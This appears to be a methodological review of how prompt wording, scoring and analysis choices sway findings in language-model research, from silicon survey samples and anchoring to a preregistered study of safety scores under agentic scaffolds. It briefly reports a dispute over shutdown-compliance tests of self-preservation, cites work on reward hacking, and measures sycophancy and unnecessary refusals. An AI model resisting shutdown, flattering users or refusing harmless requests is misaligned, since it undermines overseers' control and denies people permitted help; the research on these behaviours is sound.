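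But even for prediction, a test set protects only the last step. In earlier work by members of the same team, one model could predict with nearly 100 percent accuracy whether a social media post would be shared at least ten times. When the team instead predicted how many times each post would be shared, the predictions explained only about 35 percent of the variation. Very few posts reach ten shares, so a model can be right nearly every time by predicting that no post will. Both results could come from a properly held-out test set, and a researcher could publish only the more impressive one. The optimizer dispute also arose despite held-out data and largely public code, because neither determined how much tuning each optimizer should get.

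A more basic problem in experiments on behavior is choosing a prompt that fairly tests the behavior. In the shutdown dispute, Gemini complied in 7, 84 or 100 percent of episodes, depending on the prompt. If DeepMind had set aside half of the 1,000 episodes for each prompt as a test set, the two halves would almost certainly have matched to within a few points, because they used the same prompt. That match would not have shown which prompt was a fair test of self-preservation. Palisade's published transcripts helped DeepMind raise a better objection, but nobody could tell from them whether the objection was right.

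A closer equivalent to a test set would hold out prompts instead of episodes. Someone else could write a set of prompt wordings, and the experimenter could predict the results before seeing how the model responds to any of them. This would expose a finding that depends on one wording that happened to work. But the experimenter and the likely critics would first have to agree on which wordings belong in the set.

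### Whether the practice spread

The workshops did not become a regular part of the field. dblp's *NIPS Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* lists proceedings for only 2020 and 2021. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) found in *Preregistering NLP Research* that people in language processing research rarely discussed preregistration, and proposed questions for a standard form. *Reproducibility* (2025) reported that AI research venues still did not require it. Vaccaro has since asked conferences and journals to make authors at least state whether they preregistered and, if not, explain why.

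Multiverse analysis also spread slowly. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) found no earlier study in software engineering that explicitly used it. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), which applies the method to three cases in computational social science, warns against adding billions of questionable specifications because they are easy to compute. It recommends that independent experts check the full list of specifications before anyone runs them.

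By late 2026, some researchers were preregistering without any workshop or journal by saving dated plans in the same repository as their code, much as Hofman and colleagues had suggested. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, lists each registered analysis beside every recorded departure from the plan. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), on models of fluid motion, records an amendment made seven minutes after registration. It also discloses that about 70 pilot runs preceded the first study and cannot be reproduced from the repository.

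Without referees, researchers have to find the faults in their own plans. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) reports that a program written to enforce its registration had never been switched on, as far as the researchers could tell. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), the researchers planned how to interpret one comparison if it showed a rise of at least five percentage points or a change of less than five, but not if it showed a fall of five or more, which they realized was the most likely result.

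## Simulated survey respondents and anchoring: varying the prompt thousands of ways

Surrogate models are hard to apply to prompts, so measuring how much a finding depends on the prompt requires running many prompts. Three recent studies did this by listing a few options for each of several choices and combining them, which quickly produces hundreds or thousands of specifications.

### 252 ways to simulate 85 people

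Some social scientists now have language models fill in questionnaires in place of people, and call the resulting data silicon samples. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) examined how much these data depend on the way a researcher produces them.

Cummins started with 85 people who had completed two questionnaires. One measures belief in a just world, the idea that people generally get what they deserve. The other compares people's gut feelings toward African Americans and European Americans. Cummins then had nine language models predict each person's answers at several temperatures or levels of reasoning effort, for 28 settings in all. The prompts included a full demographic profile of the person, only their age and gender, or no information about them. They presented the questions all at once, one questionnaire at a time, or one by one.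 Combining these choices gives 28 × 3 × 3 = 252 configurations.

Cummins compared the simulated answers with the real ones in three ways.

| Criterion | Benchmark | Silicon samples |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking people: correlation between real and predicted scores | 1 would be perfect | −0.27 to 0.36 for just-world beliefs, −0.25 to 0.32 for gut feelings |
| Distribution of scores: how far scores must move, as a fraction of the scale, to turn one distribution into the other | 0.03 and 0.02 between two resampled sets of human data | 0.19 and 0.07 on average |
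| Relationship: correlation between the two questionnaires | 0.26 in the human data | −0.26 to 0.71 |

No configuration ranked people well. Several came close on the third criterion, but small changes could undo this. The best estimate, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, when it was given full profiles and asked one question at a time. With the same prompts, the estimate was 0.17 at a temperature of 0, 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5.

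Some of this spread is due to chance. If every configuration's true correlation were the average, 0.21, samples of 85 would still give estimates from roughly −0.1 to 0.5. The observed range is clearly wider, so the choices probably mattered, but the drop from 0.24 to 0.00 could be chance. The human benchmark is also uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.45.

Cummins found little evidence that one configuration works well for everything. Configurations that ranked people relatively well on one questionnaire tended to do so on the other, with a correlation of 0.40. But the configurations that best matched the distribution of just-world scores were hardly better than the rest at matching the distribution of gut feelings (0.12). For gut feelings, how well a configuration ranked people was uncorrelated with how well it matched the distribution (0.00). A researcher who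 tuned a silicon sample on one criterion could easily choose a configuration that does badly on another.

The later journal version of *The Threat of Analytic Flexibility in Using Large Language Models* adds a second study, which revisits a published use of silicon samples by Argyle and colleagues. Cummins tried 66 alternative configurations and compared the pattern of associations among the simulated answers with the pattern in the human data. The correlation between the two patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so a researcher could have called the resemblance weak or strong depending on which configuration they ran.

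### A partisan difference that kept its direction

In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh (2026) used what they call prompt specification curve analysis to test a simpler finding, that simulated Democrats and Republicans give different answers. They asked six models three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. They varied the model, the persona, the framing of the question, the register of the system prompt, the temperature and the number of worked examples. These choices combine into 2,592 specifications, and the analysis covers 600 of them, apparently a sample.

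The partisan difference kept its direction in 95 percent of specifications on two of the questions and in 83 percent on the third. Crainic and colleagues calculated a threshold of about 49 percent from shuffled data. Each prompt here produces new answers, whereas the hurricane specifications all used the same storms. A chance result in one specification is therefore less likely to recur in the others, so agreement among them is stronger evidence.

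The simulated difference was less accurate in size than in direction. On the questions that Crainic and colleagues considered well posed, the gap between simulated partisans was 1.71 to 2.17 times as large as the gap between real ones. A researcher could therefore find the right direction with almost every prompt and still overestimate the gap. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), a study of how consistently language models label text, argues more generally that agreement between prompts measures stability and cannot replace evidence of validity.

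### How much of the variation comes from each choice

Crainic and colleagues also asked which choices moved the results most. They used a statistic called eta-squared (η²), the share of the total variation that one choice accounts for:

η² = variation between the averages of the options ÷ total variation.

Both quantities are sums of squared distances from the overall average. An invented grid with two framings and two models shows the calculation. Each entry is the partisan gap in percentage points.

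| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing A | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| Framing B | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| Average | 35 | 35 | 35 |

The four gaps differ from the overall average by 15, 5, −15 and −5, so the total variation is 225 + 25 + 225 + 25 = 500. The part that comes from framing is found by replacing each gap with the average for its framing. Every entry is then 10 points from the overall average, which gives 4 × 100 = 400 and an η² of 400/500 = 0.8. The two models have the same average, so the η² for the model is 0. The remaining 0.2 is an interaction, because Model 1 has the larger gap under one framing and the smaller gap under the other. A choice can therefore matter even when its η² is 0, since switching models here changes the gap by 10 points under either framing.

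On the real question about gun control, framing explained the most variation (η² = 0.160), followed by the model (η² = 0.065), and the difference was statistically significant. On the other two questions, the model explained the most variation. A researcher who studied only gun control might have concluded that framing always matters most.

Even on gun control, the individual choices explain only part of the variation. The largest share was 0.160, the model's share was 0.065, and none of the other four choices had a larger share than the model. In a balanced grid, the six shares therefore add up to at most 0.160 + 5 × 0.065, or about 0.49. At least half of the variation must have come from particular combinations of choices or from random differences between runs, so the average effect of each framing would not be enough to predict the result of a new combination.

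The shares also depend on which options the researchers included. Adding one extreme framing would raise the share for framing, even if nobody would use that framing in practice. Because η² is a proportion, a choice can account for a large share of the variation even when the total variation is too small to matter.

Knowing how much answers vary when the prompt stays the same helps researchers judge the effect of wording. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures this variation separately for each model and question, using the standard deviation of answers to one wording repeated with ten random seeds. The researchers then calculate the standard deviation across 30 wordings at a temperature of 0 and compare both numbers with the spread between models. If the 30 wordings produce no more variation than the ten repetitions, there is little reason to attribute the variation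 to the wording.

### Anchoring in 2,430 specifications

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just seen. It is one of the best-replicated findings about human judgment, and many researchers have looked for it in language models. Vaccaro used it to show how much results can depend on the experimental setup.

Psychologists measure anchoring with an index, usually the shift in the estimates divided by the shift in the anchors. Suppose a model's estimates of a river's length average 900 kilometers after it sees the number 500, and 1,100 after it sees 1,000. The estimates moved by 200 and the anchors by 500, so the index is 0.4. An index of 0 means that the anchor had no effect, and a negative index means that the estimates moved away from it. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6.

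Vaccaro calculated an index for every combination of these options:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Model | Nine, from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families |
| System prompt | Human-like persona, incentive for accuracy or none |
| Distance of the anchor | High, medium or low |
| Delivery of the anchor | As a comparison, embedded in the text or mentioned incidentally |
| Question | Five estimation questions |
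| Outliers | Include or exclude |

This gives 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications. The outlier rule affects only the analysis, so there are 1,215 ways of running the experiment. The index ranged from strongly negative to more than 1, well above the usual human range.

A selective researcher could use this variety to report anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring, and could even make the chosen result look robust. Vaccaro imagines a paper that reports consistent, human-like anchoring in three models from different families. Readers would normally find this reassuring, but the researcher could have picked these models from 84 possible groups of three among nine models, along with the question and system prompt that suited them.

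### Whether one effect survived and the other did not

The partisan difference held up in its multiverse analysis, while the claim that language models show human-like anchoring did not. But the two studies used different standards. Crainic and colleagues counted how often the effect had the same direction, while Vaccaro emphasized the range of the estimates. That range can only widen as a researcher adds specifications, and a single odd result can stretch it.

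Each study's results could look different if they were reported the way the other study reported its own. On one of the election questions, 17 percent of specifications did not show the usual partisan difference, so a report that gave only the range might have made that effect look fragile too. Anchoring could have been positive in most of the 2,430 specifications even though the results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Vaccaro says that the simulation does not settle whether anchoring in language models is real. A fair comparison would apply the same statistics to both effects, such as the median and the share of results with the predicted sign.

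The two effects also differ in that a persona with a party affiliation gives the model an obvious reason to answer a political question differently, while a number mentioned in passing gives it much less reason to change an estimate.

### What each side could still object to

None of the nine models Cummins tested had special training to imitate survey respondents, and Cummins did not reword the questions. Better configurations for silicon samples may well exist, but finding one would not resolve the disagreement among those Cummins tried. To dismiss that disagreement, a defender of silicon samples would have to show that the poor configurations were not defensible choices.

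For the ranking criterion, this objection is partly right. In 84 of the 252 configurations, the prompt contained no information about the person, so the model could rank the 85 people only by luck. Cummins found somewhat higher correlations with full profiles, but even those were low. A defender could add that demographic facts may not reveal much about these attitudes. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) point out in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that human answers are hard to predict from other information about the same person, and that people often answer the same question differently on different occasions.

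Defenders of anchoring could similarly object that the specifications are not equivalent in Del Giudice and Gangestad's sense, because a direct comparison with a number probably influences the answer more than an incidental mention does. The anchor should also have little effect when a model has memorized the correct answer. Defenders could therefore predict an index between 0.3 and 0.6 for direct comparisons on questions the model cannot answer from memory. If they chose these conditions after looking at Vaccaro's curve, they would need to test the prediction in a new experiment with new questions.

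The partisan result has a different weakness. The models may be reproducing what Democrats and Republicans really think, or they may be repeating stereotypes about the parties. Either would produce a difference in the same direction under nearly every prompt, so 95 percent agreement does not favor one explanation over the other. The exaggerated gap fits the stereotype explanation better, and Hullman and colleagues cite several studies in which models caricatured social groups or gave less varied answers than people do. A better test might describe voters' lives without naming their party and measure how much of the difference remains.

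Untested prompts threaten a stable result more than an unstable one. Adding a thousand specifications could not narrow Vaccaro's range, but one new type of persona could reveal that the partisan difference depends on naming the party. Cummins also warns against choosing prompt variations based on what would influence people. One team had claimed that a language model showed an analog of the human self, arguing that nothing else could explain its behavior in their experiment. Cummins replied that this reasoning might work for human participants, but that language models respond to features nobody would expect to matter.

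### Robustness audits

One example of such a feature comes from simulations in which several language models interact. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In every round, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. Every prompt told the model to be strategic and maximize its payoff, but the researchers wrote this persona as prose in some prompts and as a bulleted list or a table in others.

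In their follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2 percent of the time with the prose version and 23.0 percent with the bulleted list. The largest difference between any two formats was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Testing only DeepSeek-V3.2 would have suggested that the format had little effect. Changing how the prompt displayed the game's history had a much smaller effect, with a maximum difference of 6.2 points for GPT-5.2.

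The effect also depended on the opponent. Switching from prose to the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against programs that followed fixed strategies, and by 75 when two copies of the model played each other. A small change in one player's behavior can alter the other's response, which then affects the next round. For DeepSeek-V3.2, however, interaction slightly reduced the effect of the prompt. Testing a model alone may therefore be a poor guide to how much the prompt matters in a group.

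Ye and colleagues argue that scientific claims from such simulations should be no stronger than the robustness audits supporting them. In an audit, researchers state their claim, list the choices that could affect it, and register which variations they will try and what results would count as preserving the claim. After running the variations, they classify the claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation or inconclusive. For example, if a simulated echo chamber forms only in some kinds of social network, the claim may still hold for those networks, but if it forms only when the personas are written as bulleted lists, it is probably an artifact.

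The main practical objection is that testing many variations is expensive. Ye and colleagues concede that no study can test them all, and they ask for less testing when a simulation only suggests hypotheses than when it guides policy. They advise researchers to start with the choices closest to the claimed mechanism, try a meaningful range of options for each, and include several families of models. The advice is sensible, but it again relies on the researcher's judgment about what might matter.

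Their own two papers show how unstable that judgment can be. Both simulate 100 agents with fixed opinions exchanging posts. In the first paper, showing GPT-5.2 agents more recommended posts significantly increased their contact with like-minded agents, while changing how often agents were active had no significant effect. In the follow-up, activity had a significant effect and the number of recommended posts did not. Someone who used the first paper to decide what to audit would have skipped how often agents were active, which mattered in the second.

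### The wordings nobody tried

In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) reviewed 27 papers from leading journals in which researchers used language models to measure social concepts, mostly by labeling text. Some of the researchers justified their prompt by comparing it with others. Desai and colleagues object that this comparison only identifies the best of a "limited, arbitrarily chosen set of variations" that reflects the researchers' intuitions.

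The same objection applies to a large multiverse. Vaccaro's 2,430 specifications contain only three system prompts and three ways of delivering the anchor. Adding a tenth model would create 270 more specifications but no new wording. If a fourth way of delivering the anchor reversed the effect, the existing results would not show it. The number of options for each choice is therefore more informative than the total number of specifications. If the researcher picked the options by hand, even a large number of them puts no statistical limit on how results might differ under untested options.

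Hullman and colleagues argue that when a language model predicts human behavior well in selected cases, this cannot rule out systematic errors in others. But if researchers first define a finite set of scenarios and then test a random sample of them, they can calculate a confidence interval for the model's accuracy across the whole set.

The same approach could work for prompts. Suppose two research groups agree on a list of 10,000 wordings, and one of them draws 60 at random. If the effect appears with all 60, they can be 95 percent confident that it is missing from no more than about 5 percent of the list. If it were missing from more than that, the chance of drawing 60 successes would be less than 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.046. Wordings that the experimenter selected by hand would not support this conclusion, whether there were 60 of them or 2,592.

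The limit applies only to the wordings on the list, and up to about 500 of those 10,000 could still fail. That may be enough to support a claim that an effect is common, but not a claim that a model never behaves in some way. As with a held-out set of prompts, the limit will also convince only critics who accepted the list beforehand.

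## Safety scores under scaffolds: a registered study with a specification curve

In late 2024, government institutes in the United States, Britain and Singapore tested one language model on the same mathematics benchmark with the same style of prompt and got different results. They traced the differences to length limits and to the programs that read the answers. David Gringras, who came to AI research from medicine, recounts this in *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a post from early 2026. He writes that if three medical laboratories had disagreed like this about one blood sample, it would have triggered an investigation.

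Gringras then ran an experiment that combined preregistration with a specification curve. Developers often measure safety by sending benchmark questions straight to a model, but many people use models inside scaffolds. He wanted to know whether the scores still hold when a model runs inside a scaffold. He revised the analysis later in 2026, which changed several of the numbers in the post.

### Four benchmarks, with and without scaffolds

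The experiment used six models: Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. The 2,617 questions came from four sources.

| Benchmark | Questions | What counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 800 | Choosing the correct person, or "unknown" if the passage does not say, instead of following a stereotype |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | Choosing the true answer over popular misconceptions |
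| Sycophancy | 500 | Choosing an answer other than the one the user favors |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 500 | Helping with 375 harmless requests that sound dangerous, and refusing 125 harmful ones |

Each model received the questions directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticizes the first copy's answer, and the first copy can then revise it. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into smaller ones, answers each in a separate call and combines the answers.

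The design specified 62,808 evaluations, and 60,112 remained after exclusions. A program scored the first three benchmarks by reading the letter of the chosen option. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the refusal benchmark, which supplied 19.3 percent of the evaluations. To blind the judge, software first removed traces of the scaffold and any text in which a model identified itself.

Before collecting the data, Gringras registered his predictions, the statistical analysis and the margin within which he would count an effect as negligible. He expected safety to fall steadily as scaffolds became more complex.

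### Showing that an effect is negligible

| Condition | Safe answers | Difference from direct, in points | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.2 |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 | −1.5 to −0.2 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 | −8.1 to −6.4 |

All three differences are statistically significant, but with this many evaluations even a trivial difference can be. In a small study, a serious difference can fail to reach significance, and researchers may then wrongly report that the scaffold had no effect.

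An equivalence test asks whether a difference is too small to matter. Researchers first choose a margin, Δ, below which they would treat a difference as negligible. They then try to reject two hypotheses:

- the true difference is −Δ or lower;
- the true difference is +Δ or higher.

If they can reject both at the 5 percent level, they conclude that the true difference lies between −Δ and +Δ. This procedure, called TOST (two one-sided tests), gives the same answer as checking whether the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because each test allows a 5 percent error on its own side.

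Gringras had registered a margin of 2 points. ReAct's estimated effect is −0.8 points, with a 90 percent interval from −1.19 to −0.30, which implies a standard error of about 0.27 points. ReAct passes because the estimate is more than four standard errors above the lower margin of −2 and even further from the upper one. The multi-agent scaffold also passes, with an interval from −1.37 to −0.28. Both effects are statistically significant but negligible by the registered standard.

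Suppose a smaller study had found the same difference of −0.8 with a standard error of 2 points. Its 90 percent interval would run from −4.1 to 2.5. The difference would not be significant, but the study would not show that it was negligible, because a loss of 4 points would remain possible. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* argues that most papers on AI safety evaluation do not distinguish between a nonsignificant difference and a negligible one.

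When accounts disagree, an equivalence test makes it possible to refute a prediction of "some effect". If an account implies that any scaffold lowers safety by at least 2 points on average, the pooled results for ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold count against it. But the researcher has to choose the margin before seeing the results. Both scaffolds would have failed the test with a margin of 1 point and passed with 1.5 points, so a researcher who had already seen the intervals could have picked a margin to get either result.

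A registered margin can still be poorly chosen. Gringras chose 2 percentage points as the smallest difference he thought could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. A critic could object that a fall from 98 to 96 percent doubles the number of unsafe answers. This objection does not depend on the results, so the critic could have raised it before the experiment.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

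Pooling hides much larger differences. The next table compares each scaffold with direct questioning, using only cases where a model answered the same question both ways.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.21 | −7.55 | −8.31 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.63 | +4.13 | −19.35 |
| Sycophancy | +0.28 | +2.06 | +0.24 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.24 | −0.48 | +6.68 |

Of these twelve differences, only ReAct's first three and the multi-agent scaffold's last pass the equivalence test. The multi-agent scaffold looks harmless overall because gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy offset most of its loss on BBQ. It would have failed the overall test with a larger share of BBQ questions.

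The results differ even more between individual models. Under map-reduce, the share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0 to 32.2 percent for Opus and rose from 11.0 to 29.8 percent for Llama. The two effects differ by 35.6 points on the same 500 questions, while the average over all models hardly changed. Someone who tested only one of these two models would have concluded that map-reduce makes models more sycophantic, or less, depending on which one they tested.

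On BBQ, the multi-agent scaffold lowered accuracy only on questions that the passage answers, from 84.9 to 67.9 percent. Accuracy on the unanswerable questions rose slightly. A critic that looks for bias may cause the model to change a correct answer to "unknown".

To examine this, Gringras sent 300 BBQ questions through chains of four calls that differed only in their instructions. With minimal instructions, no model's accuracy changed by more than 4 points. With instructions to check aggressively for bias, accuracy fell in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. A similar check for misconceptions raised every model's score on 300 TruthfulQA questions, by up to 18.7 points. Because the number of calls was constant, the instructions must have caused most of the change. A result about "multi-agent scaffolds" therefore partly reflects one critic's prompt. Gringras had registered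 predictions for this follow-up too, but he did not apply the registered tests and exclusions, so the results are descriptive.

The choice of benchmark explained 15.1 percent of the variation in whether an answer was safe, while the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5 percent. A factor that explains little variation on average can still have large effects in particular combinations, as with the partisan gap between simulated voters. For example, DeepSeek's score on TruthfulQA varied by 47.5 points across the four conditions.

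Gringras also asked whether the four benchmarks could be combined into one overall safety score. He estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably such a score would distinguish models across different benchmarks and scaffolds. The post reported 0.000 and called separate reporting "a mathematical necessity". The revised estimate is 0.251, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. Five models are too few to tell whether an overall score is useless or quite good, and that uncertainty is reason enough not to base a deployment decision on it.

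### The scaffold that dropped the answer options

Safety stayed nearly level for the first two scaffolds and dropped sharply for map-reduce, whereas Gringras had predicted a steady decline with complexity. He traced the text through the scaffold and found what may explain the drop. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and when map-reduce split a question into smaller ones, the calls that answered them hardly ever received the answer options. This would be a simpler explanation than models behaving less safely when they break a problem into parts.

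He recorded 723 map-reduce calls. Half of the 150 original questions contained recognizable answer options. After the model split up the questions, options appeared in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker call, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third. The final call included the whole question again, but it had to work from answers the workers had written without the options.

Gringras then changed the scaffold so that every worker received the options, and tested five models on 100 questions from TruthfulQA and 100 from BBQ.

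| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Opus gave 32 fewer safe answers under map-reduce, and including the options raised the count by 29. Across the five models, including the options recovered 103 of the 173 lost safe answers, or about 60 percent.

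Gringras also tested whether long reasoning caused the loss by asking models to reason step by step without splitting the question or dropping the options. Their scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered scores by 5.5 to 30 points on the same questions. The length of the reasoning alone therefore does not explain the loss.

Gringras proposed that missing options explained the result after seeing it. Without a test, this would have been one more post hoc objection, but it predicted that restoring the options would restore the scores, and the Llama results show that this prediction could have failed. The shutdown dispute lacked such a test, because the clarified prompt might have changed the question as well as removing a fault.

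The experiment leaves about 40 percent of the loss unexplained. The modified scaffold also told workers to take the options into account, so it changed the instructions as well as the information. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* had concluded that "the scaffold finding was actually a format finding." After the revision, Gringras called the lost options a plausible explanation for part of the decline, a claim that fits the table better.

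Whether the missing answer options count as a fault also depends on the research question. Anyone who runs these benchmarks through this scaffold will see the lower scores, and Gringras calls the effect "operationally real". But people using a deployed system rarely ask multiple-choice questions, so a drop in scores caused by missing options is weak evidence of how safely the system would treat them. The missing options are also a serious fault in a test of whether splitting up a task weakens a model's safety training.

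### Multiple choice against open questions

The discovery led Gringras to compare the two formats directly. He gave five models 220 questions, once with answer options and once without. The questions came from three of the safety benchmarks, with the general knowledge test MMLU and questions about AI systems as controls.

| Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points, before rounding |
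|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 points between formats. The format also changed which model looked best. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic with multiple choice, scoring 57.1 percent to Opus's 42.1, but with open questions Opus scored 75.0 percent and GPT-5.2 scored 60.0.

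Switching from multiple-choice to open questions also changed the scorer, from a program to a judge model. If the judge was lenient, the models might score higher on open questions without being any safer. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* argues that a lenient judge would have raised the control scores too, but the controls are weaker than this suggests. Only ten questions were about AI, so the confidence interval for the difference between formats on those questions runs from −16 to +15 points. Some of the open MMLU questions referred to answer options that had been removed, which probably lowered their scores. The judge also had separate instructions for each benchmark and could have been lenient on one and strict on another. A better check would be to have people rescore the open answers without knowing which model wrote them.

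The size of the gap varied. The post gave the multiple-choice BBQ score as 83.0 percent, which made the gap 16.2 points instead of 4.8. The open-ended score was 99.2 percent both times.

### When the scoring rule makes the finding

Hua and colleagues found that Gemma-2's accuracy varied much less between prompt templates when a judge model did the scoring. They used the same twelve templates with both scoring methods, which makes the effect of scoring easier to isolate. The conventional method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options, rather than scoring a written answer, and can miss what the model would have said.

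They also checked whether different templates ranked models in the same order. A rank correlation of 1 means two templates give the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. For the four models scored both ways, the average correlation was as follows:

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA, elementary science | 0.42 | 0.74 |
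| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation. This is convincing for average scores on the easier benchmarks, but on GPQA Diamond, where the correlation is 0.50, the ranking still depends a fair amount on the template.

Individual answers were also less stable than averages. Human annotators read the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks under all twelve templates. For 73 percent of the questions, the answers were all correct or all incorrect, but for GPQA Diamond the figure was 52 percent. Gains and losses from changing the template can cancel in a benchmark average, but they matter to someone who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer.

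The judge in these experiments was also given the correct answer. Not every question about behavior has an answer key, and whether a reply counts as a refusal is often debatable. Gringras's refusal benchmark shows how much can depend on that decision. His registration specified a judge model, but an earlier version of his analysis used a program that looked for typical refusal phrases. The two scorers agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.35 over 11,622 responses (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Gringras compared them on five exploratory findings, four of which have simple numerical results.

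| Finding | Phrase matching | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in unnecessary refusals under map-reduce | −15.3 points | −13.7 points |
| Change in three-way agreement | −28.6 points | 0.0 points |
| DeepSeek's change on borderline requests | −14.2 points | +3.6 points |
| Scaffold calls that leaked information | 39.3% | 4.4% |

With the phrase matcher, the first finding would have been about the same, but the conclusions from the other four would have been different, partly because the matcher mistook long, explanatory refusals for partial compliance. The fifth finding, which divided models by where in the scaffold they refused, held under the judge for clear-cut requests but not for borderline ones.

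The judge is also imperfect. A second judge, Opus, gave the same verdict in 94.7 percent of 3,451 checked ratings (kappa 0.86). GPT-5.2 agreed less well in a smaller check of the same benchmark (kappa 0.49).

Gringras found two errors in his comparison of commercial agent frameworks by reading the prompts and replies. The first inflated the gap between two frameworks on the questions about AI. His program looked for a single capital letter, so in replies such as "I can determine that..." it counted the pronoun as the answer. This mainly affected one framework, whose template encouraged long replies, while the other's encouraged a bare letter. Correcting the error reduced the gap from 48 points to 15. The second error was that the software had left the answer options out of the BBQ prompts. As a result, no model ever chose "unknown" in any framework, which looked like severe bias.

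These cases suggest an order for investigating objections. If a critic blames a prompt's wording for a result, researchers can first rescore the stored replies with another method, which doesn't require running the tested model again. If the result changes, the wording may have had little to do with the original result.

### What the specification curve covered

Gringras listed 29 choices that a researcher could reasonably make differently, covering scoring, statistics, data, the removal of identifying text and the configuration of the experiment. With only two options each, they would make more than 500 million specifications. The primary curve varied three of them:

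- all four benchmarks, or all except sycophancy, or all except the refusal benchmark;
- all six models, or all except Opus, or all except DeepSeek;
- unreadable answers counted as unsafe, or left out.

This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 specifications. The estimates are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The odds of a safe answer are the number of safe answers divided by the number of unsafe ones, about 3.15 for direct questions and 2.18 for map-reduce. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.69, and adjusting for the model and benchmark changes the ratio to 0.64.

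For map-reduce, the 18 ratios ranged from 0.51 to 0.73, and all were statistically significant. The multi-agent scaffold had a significant effect in 15 specifications and ReAct in 12. At least two of ReAct's significant effects were improvements, so the direction of its effect depended on what was included in the average. The benchmark table shows why, since ReAct's only sizable loss is on the refusal questions.

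A larger exploratory curve varied nine choices over five models, giving 384 specifications. Map-reduce appeared in 256 of them. It lowered the odds of a safe answer in 249 of those, and the decrease was significant in 233.

Gringras registered a plan to run between 1,000 and 2,000 specifications and 500 random shuffles of the data, but ran fewer specifications and did not report the joint test that Simonsohn and colleagues used for the hurricane data. Without that test, the agreement among the 18 results is less impressive than it looks, because they all draw on largely the same answers. It does show that the drop under map-reduce does not come from one benchmark, one unusual model or the treatment of unreadable answers.

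The primary curve cannot explain why the scores dropped. All 18 specifications used the same map-reduce scaffold, whose workers rarely saw the options, so the results would have been just as consistent if the missing options had caused the entire drop. The curve also did not reveal that the program had mistaken a pronoun for an answer. Analyzing the same replies in many ways cannot correct a fault in how the researcher produced them.

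### Errors in the registered plan

The registration contained a serious mistake. The 500 questions meant to measure sycophancy came from the wrong part of a collection and asked about AI systems, for example whether the model uses a self-attention mechanism, so a model could not flatter anyone by answering them. After he had begun collecting data, Gringras replaced them with questions in which a user expresses an opinion. He recorded the change in a dated addendum to the registration and kept the old questions as a control.

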